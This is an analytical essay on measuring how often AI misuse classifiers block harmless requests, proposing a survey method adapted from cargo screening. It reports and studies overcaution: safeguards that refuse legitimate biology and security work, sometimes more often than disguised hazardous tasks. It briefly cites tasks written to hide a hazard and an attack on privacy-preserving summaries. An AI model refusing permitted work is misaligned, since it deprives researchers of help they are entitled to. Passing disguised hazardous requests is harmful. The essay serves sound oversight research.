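Suppose a company's classifier flags 1,000 harmless requests a day. Students send 900 of them and lose help worth $1 each time, while drug researchers send 100 and lose help worth $500 each time. The total loss is $50,900, of which the researchers bear 98%. If the company stops flagging 500 of the students' requests, it halves the number of false alarms but reduces the loss by only 1%.

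Preventing an epidemic may well benefit everybody enough to justify frustrating a few thousand biologists, but an average flag rate does not measure the total harms and benefits needed to judge that. The harm could also be greater than it looks, because patients suffer too if a drug arrives late.

Another defence is that the affected professionals can instead get access through the companies' verification programmes. If most people whose work resembles misuse could join, the flag rate on the general service would be a much better guide to the harm that flagging does. The remaining losses would fall mainly on the people these programmes leave out.

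### Widening the definition of danger

The closest parallel between the two kinds of screening is the effect of changing the screen's target. In Henderson's survey, screening for a complete weapon gave false alarms on about 1% of the port's containers, while screening for a small sample of nuclear material gave them on most. Anthropic similarly broadened its target for Fable 5, from a narrow set of weapons questions to most of biology and chemistry.

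A wider definition increases the flag rate even if the classifier never makes a mistake, as these invented figures show.

| What the company decides to block | Share of all requests |
|---|---|
| Detailed weapons instructions | 0.001% |
| The above and research on dangerous pathogens and toxins | 0.05% |
| The above and all other professional biology and chemistry | 0.5% |
| All biology and chemistry, including homework and health questions | 5% |

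The last definition blocks 5,000 times as many requests as the first. The biggest increase comes when the definition starts to cover something that ordinary people do often. For a biology classifier, that is asking about schoolwork and symptoms, which is the equivalent of shipping heavy pallets in the case of Henderson's scanner.

Cargo screening and AI misuse classification count errors differently. A flagged pallet of flour is a false alarm no matter how small a piece of plutonium the officers are looking for, but an AI company that widens its rules can count the newly blocked requests as correct decisions. Publishing the flag rate for each subject would avoid this problem, because that rate does not depend on which flags the company considers correct.

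Narrowing the definition has the opposite effect. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting people search for software vulnerabilities, and it said that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from its security safeguards. In the same announcement, it described this as 60% fewer false positives. But Anthropic had previously meant to block some of the vulnerability searches it now allows, so part of the drop came from the rule change rather than a more accurate classifier. Similarly, a port that stopped looking for small samples would have fewer alarms even if its scanners did not improve.

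A nuclear weapon needs a minimum amount of material, so a port can decide to search for that amount and accept missing smaller amounts. There is no comparable minimum for dangerous help from an AI model, and help with one step of a project may become worth blocking as models become more capable.

The availability of other tools supports the opposite conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers should judge a model by how much risk it adds to what already exists. The three open-weight models in Saebo and colleagues' benchmark rarely refused, and succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the team could check. Attackers can use a free model instead of a closed one, while harmless users of closed models still face false alarms.

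### How far apart the two sides are

There is good evidence that a narrow classifier can screen for detailed weapons instructions. It can find their signature in the answer, and Anthropic has run one that flagged only one request in 2,000. Even the broader safeguards on newer models may now do little to reduce performance in some kinds of science. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, while Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 75.3%. That gap is well within the margin of error that Anthropic gave for the test in September. But a test covering many sciences may contain little of the biology that the safeguards restrict, and Anthropic decided that narrow screening was not enough for its most capable models.

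Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a model could be certain not to assist bioterrorists only if it refused to help with any bioengineering. Anthropic later came close to what they described when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Part of their case has weakened with time. They argued that information about creating pathogens was already easy to find online and that the hard part was the laboratory work, which AI might help with somewhat. Anthropic now says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor abilities they could not find anywhere else. Blocking is therefore more valuable, but a researcher's request is still just as hard to tell from an attacker's.

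Their position is also less absolute than their title suggests, because they make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first made the same exception for sexual images of adults who had not consented, then accepted a reader's point that a model cannot determine who has consented. They still consider refusing all nude images a worthwhile trade-off, but think refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. A published reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, likewise argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others elsewhere, and that developers have to decide case by case.

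A screen does not always need to detect intent. A company can reasonably refuse everyone who sends a certain kind of request if few people have a good reason to send it, or if those people lose little when refused. For nude images, Narayanan and Kapoor think the loss is small enough to justify refusing everyone. For virology and vulnerability research, whether a blanket refusal is reasonable depends on how many legitimate users ask such questions and how much they need the answers. The companies have published neither figure.

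## How to measure benign look-alikes in AI traffic

An AI company could find out how many legitimate requests its classifiers stop by adapting Henderson's cargo survey, which set a threshold from model weapons and counted the ordinary containers that crossed it. The study would have five steps:

1. Write down which requests count as threats.
2. Run the classifier on known examples and find the threshold that catches a stated share of them, such as 95%.
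3. Apply that threshold to a random sample of real traffic.
4. Have experts judge how many of the flagged requests are harmless.
5. Report the results for each topic, product and type of user.

An outside auditor could also run it, if the company gave the auditor access to the classifier and a sample of traffic.

### Defining the threat

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biology questions into three sets, for which fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts. The narrowest set (249 prompts) covers catastrophic risks, such as how to obtain live samples of dangerous pathogens. The second (149) covers dual-use research, such as general methods of engineering viruses. The team would open this set to verified scientists. The third (144) covers harmless biology, including basic questions about risky subjects.

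A company could run the survey twice, once with only the catastrophic set as the threat and once with the dual-use set added. Publishing both results would show how much the flag rate depends on how the threat is defined.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used official lists instead of expert judgment to classify protein-design tasks. A task was dual-use if the protein was a toxin or came from an organism on the US government's list of dangerous agents or in the highest biosafety level. Anyone who applies this rule will get the same answer, but the rule ignores what the user wants to do. For example, one of the dual-use prompts asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be a first step towards an antidote. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) classed a very similar task, designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin,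 as legitimate research because it resembles work on antivenom.

### Setting the threshold

To catch 95% of the 249 catastrophic prompts, a company would lower the threshold until the classifier flagged 237 of them. With so few prompts, the true detection rate for requests of this kind could be from about 92% to 97%. Setting the threshold on half the prompts and checking it on the other half would be safer, because a threshold usually performs slightly better on the examples used to choose it.

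The result also depends heavily on how well hidden the examples' purpose is. Wintermute and colleagues wrote 46 tasks with a concealed hazard. One is a request for help producing a protein that can be identified as toxic only from the attached sequence file. They gave these and 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research to 16 combinations of AI model and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% for the hazardous tasks and from 7% to 74% for the legitimate ones, and nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones. If a survey used these hazardous tasks as its known threats, catching 95% of them would probably mean blocking most ordinary biology research too.

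A company should set separate thresholds for open and disguised requests, and report the flag rate at several detection rates. Ranking systems by flag rate alone can mislead. Among the 19 models Weidener and colleagues tested, the one that best distinguished between risk levels ranked only seventh by overall refusals.

Cunningham and colleagues came close to this measurement with an early version of their two-stage system. They set the first stage's threshold to flag the "vast majority" of harmful examples from earlier testing, but did not report the exact share. About 10% of traffic crossed that threshold, and the whole system flagged 0.036% of real traffic. If both figures describe the same kind of traffic, the second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received.

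### How many requests to sample

If a classifier flags a share q of requests, the chance that n independent requests produce no flags is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n × q is about 3, so if a sample has no flags, the 95% upper limit on the flag rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 requests if none are flagged, and more if any are.

| Flags in the sample | 95% upper limit | Requests needed to show a rate below 0.05% |
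|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 12,600 |

Anthropic's 2025 test used a sample of 5,000 requests. If the true flag rate were 0.05%, a sample of that size would contain 2.5 flags on average, and about 8% of such samples would contain none. Measuring a rate takes far more data than showing that it is low. The margin of error is roughly 2/√k times the estimate, where k is the number of flags, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 100 flags, or 200,000 requests at a rate of 0.05%.

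A company can easily collect that many, because its classifier already scores every request. It could count the flags in a whole month of traffic. Sample size matters more for an auditor who receives a limited extract, and for any sample that people have to read.

A random sample may contain too few requests from a small group to measure that group's false-positive rate precisely. If a speciality makes up 0.05% of traffic, a random sample of 200,000 requests contains only about 100 from that speciality. Even if the classifier flagged none of them, the speciality's true false-positive rate could be as high as 3%. A company that wants to know how often it blocks virologists needs a separate, larger sample of virology requests.

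### Why requests from one user count for less

The 3/n rule assumes that each request is independent, but a person who asks one harmless question about cooking will probably ask more. Fifty requests from one cook reveal less about the whole stream than one request from each of 50 people. A standard approximation for the number of independent requests that a sample is worth is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

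where m is the number of requests per user and ρ measures how similar one user's requests are in whether they trigger a flag, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' requests) to 1 (all flagged or none).

Suppose an auditor receives 6,000 requests, 50 from each of 120 users, and the correlation between requests from the same user (ρ) is 0.1. The sample is equivalent to about 1,000 independent requests. If it contains no flags, the upper limit on the flag rate is about 0.3%, about six times the limit for 6,000 requests from different users.

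The auditor could avoid this problem by taking one request from each of 6,000 users. But that sample gives a user who sends one message a month the same influence as a user who sends 1,000. To estimate the rate per request, the auditor would have to weight each request by the number of requests its user sent.

One way to estimate the uncertainty in a measured rate is to repeatedly redraw whole users at random, with all their requests, and recalculate the rate each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this technique on reviews of scientific papers, redrawing whole papers because comparisons between reviews of the same paper are not independent. The technique fails if the original sample contains no flags, because every redrawn sample also gives a rate of zero.

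### Reading more of the high-scoring requests

Experts who read only flagged requests can estimate how many flags are false alarms, but not how much misuse the classifier missed. If they read a random sample of the unflagged requests, they would spend most of their time on harmless ones, such as requests for recipes or help with spreadsheets. It takes less work to read a larger share of the high-scoring requests and then weight each request to correct for the uneven sampling. In this invented example, they read 4,000 out of a million requests.

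| Classifier score | Requests in the stream | Requests read | Found harmful | Each one represents | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Low | 990,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 495 | 495 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 201 | | 1,495 |

A simple random sample of 4,000 requests would have contained only about six harmful ones, and finding 200 would have required reading about 134,000. But a third of the estimated total comes from one low-scoring request. If the experts had missed it, the estimate would have been 1,000 instead of 1,495. Oversampling measures suspicious traffic well but provides little information about rare misuse that the classifier scores as innocent.

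Pinterest has used this method daily for over a year to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company selects posts according to their views and a risk score from its safety models, then has an AI model label them. For three types of violation, using the risk score increased the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4.

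Sampling high-scoring posts too heavily can make estimates less precise. In the team's simulation, moderate use of the risk score made the margin of error 46% narrower, but very heavy use made it almost three times wider than moderate use did, because a few low-scoring posts carried very large weights. An outdated risk score also made the estimates less precise, but it didn't bias them, since the weights depend only on each post's known chance of selection.

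### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers make mistakes too, and when misuse is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false positives than true ones. Suppose that 0.1% of requests are truly harmful, and that reviewers recognise 90% of these but wrongly mark 0.5% of the rest as harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, they correctly mark 90 and wrongly mark about 500. About 85% of the requests they mark are errors, and the measured rate of misuse is 0.59%, almost six times the true rate.

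If the error rates are known, the Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from epidemiology, recovers the true rate:

true rate = (p − f) / (r − f)

Here p is the share of requests that reviewers mark as harmful, r is the share of harmful requests they recognise, and f is the share of harmless requests they wrongly mark. In the example, this gives (0.59% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), or 0.1%.

But the formula is accurate only if the company knows f almost exactly. If the company believes f is 0.4%, the formula gives 0.21%, about double the true rate. If it believes f is 0.6%, the formula gives an impossible negative rate. To measure an f of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, the company would need to test its reviewers on about 20,000 requests it knew to be harmless.

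The correction also fails when reviewers flag harmful requests only slightly more often than harmless ones, because r − f is then close to zero and small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability when AI models do the labelling.

Finding no misuse can be just as misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that reported no faults in a set of conversations but was known to miss most faults. When reviewers find no misuse in n conversations, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the misuse rate at 3/n, but only if they recognise every case. If they recognise one in five, the limit rises to 15/n, and if nobody knows how many they recognise, the review can't set an upper limit.

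Applying the correction only to flagged requests is much safer, because harmful requests are more common among them. Suppose that 20% of flagged requests are harmful, and that reviewers recognise 90% of these but wrongly mark 5% of the harmless ones as harmful. They would mark 22% of flagged requests as harmful, and the correction would bring this to 20%. If the company took f to be 4% or 6% instead of 5%, it would get about 21% or 19%. If the classifier flagged 0.05% of traffic, harmless flagged requests would make up 0.05% × 80%, or 0.04%, of all traffic.

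*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) takes this approach to police reports of car crashes, using an AI model to find cases involving pregnant women. Only about one report in 1,000 was a true case, so correcting a count taken from all the reports would have been meaningless. Among the reports that an initial filter selected, 78% were true cases, and the correction worked well.

Reviewers' error rates must also be measured on requests like the ones they will review, because reviewers who do well on obvious training examples may do much worse on the difficult requests that a classifier flags. Pinterest deals with this by having people check a random subset of the same sample that the AI model labels.

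### When experts disagree

The calculations so far assume that every request has a correct label, but experts often disagree on how to label dual-use requests. The security specialists in Saebo and colleagues' study agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a demonstration of a software flaw was safe or risky, but gave it the same score out of four only 52.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.615, below the 0.667 that Weidener and colleagues cite as the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

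If each demonstration did have a correct label, and the specialists made independent mistakes equally often in both directions, 82.4% agreement would mean that each specialist was wrong about 10% of the time. A majority vote of three would be wrong about 3% of the time. That error rate is acceptable for flagged requests but far too high for all traffic if only 0.1% of requests are harmful. Reviewers would make fewer mistakes on ordinary traffic, though, because requests such as cake recipes are easy to recognize as harmless.

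Disagreement seems common in other sensitive fields. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were desirable.

Narrower questions help labelers agree. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) had five AI models sort 3,133 prompts into those that asked for working malicious code and those that asked for security knowledge. Every pair of models reached "substantial" agreement by the usual statistical convention. But AI models can agree because they share the same mistake, so a company would still need to check some of their labels against human ones.

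Reviewers with different kinds of expertise help too. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), at least two technical and two operational experts assessed each plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. A survey of flagged biology requests could pair working virologists, who know what researchers ordinarily ask, with specialists in biological weapons.

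Majority votes reduce careless mistakes, but they do not settle differences in values. Wintermute and colleagues argue that there is no single correct level of refusal, because it depends on how much research people are willing to give up for safety. A company could therefore publish the share of flagged requests that its experts all considered harmless, the share they all considered harmful, and the share they disagreed on. Reviewers should also see some unflagged requests, without being told which ones were flagged, so that a flag does not influence their judgment.

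### Measuring private conversations

An AI conversation can reveal more personal information than a cargo scan, such as someone's illness or legal trouble. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few users or conversations. A model describes each remaining group, and another model removes any descriptions that still contain private information.

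The team tested the privacy of this process on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the original conversations contained information that could identify a person or small group, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The model that checked for private information was 98% accurate on a test set. If groups averaged 100 conversations, as Anthropic assumed when estimating Clio's cost, there were only about 50 descriptions. Finding no failures among 50 leaves an upper limit of 6% on the failure rate. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) also describes an attack that extracts private information from summaries like Clio's.

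Anthropic has used Clio to look for false alarms. An AI model scored how concerning each conversation seemed, and the team compared the average score for each group of conversations with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged them. Groups with many flags but low scores were probably harmless look-alikes. They included requests for help with CVs, security-related programming questions, and discussions of Dungeons & Dragons monsters' combat statistics. This is a cheap way to find look-alikes that nobody had thought to test for, since analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

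Clio is less useful for measuring how common benign look-alikes are. Its concern scores came from an AI model instead of experts, although they matched human rankings fairly well on 200 conversations. It also reconstructed the topics of artificial conversations less accurately when the subjects were harmful (84%) than when they were ordinary (94%). Tamkin and colleagues say it cannot find rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Clio discards small groups to protect privacy, but this could also remove the few virologists whose requests the classifier blocks most often.

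For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. A look-alike survey would probably need similar access, because a summary may omit the detail that makes a request dangerous. The experts could work inside the company's systems and release only totals to the auditor. For very small groups, the company could combine several months of data before publishing.

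The company should also decide in advance whether the reviewers' labels can lead to action against users. Pinterest uses its labels only for measurement. An AI company might reasonably make an exception for a credible weapons plot, but it should tell users that the exception exists.

OpenAI has published estimates for rare conversations about mental health.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
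|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, which is a good reason for a survey of misuse classifiers to report both. The definitions behind the suicide figures also differ slightly, because the message figure includes implicit signs. Some signs may appear only over a whole conversation, and OpenAI has since updated ChatGPT to recognise risks that emerge gradually.

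OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and that detecting something this rare means accepting some false positives. It did not say how it protected users' privacy while making the estimates, nor did it publish the detector's error rates. Those rates matter because a false-positive rate of 0.01% per message would be enough to produce the entire figure for psychosis and mania.

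### Which parts companies have published

Researchers and companies have already published versions of most of the steps, but separately and for different systems.

| Part of the study | What has been published |
|---|---|
| Threat definitions with test examples | Biology prompts from Marshall and colleagues and security tasks from Saebo and colleagues |
| Real traffic flagged at a threshold set from known threats | About 10% for one first-stage classifier, from Cunningham and colleagues, without the exact detection rate |
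| Real traffic flagged by a complete system | 0.05%, also from Cunningham and colleagues |
| Share of flagged requests that are harmless | Examples from Tamkin and colleagues, but no overall figure |
| Flag rates by topic, product and type of user | No full breakdown |
| Sampling and correction for labelling errors | Methods from Dobi and colleagues, who kept Pinterest's actual rates confidential |

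No AI company appears to have published a study in which experts judged a random sample of flagged requests, though the labour would be modest. Three experts who each spent five minutes per request on 1,000 flagged requests would need 250 hours in total. The margin of error on the share that were harmless would be at most about three percentage points, not counting the experts' mistakes or disagreements.
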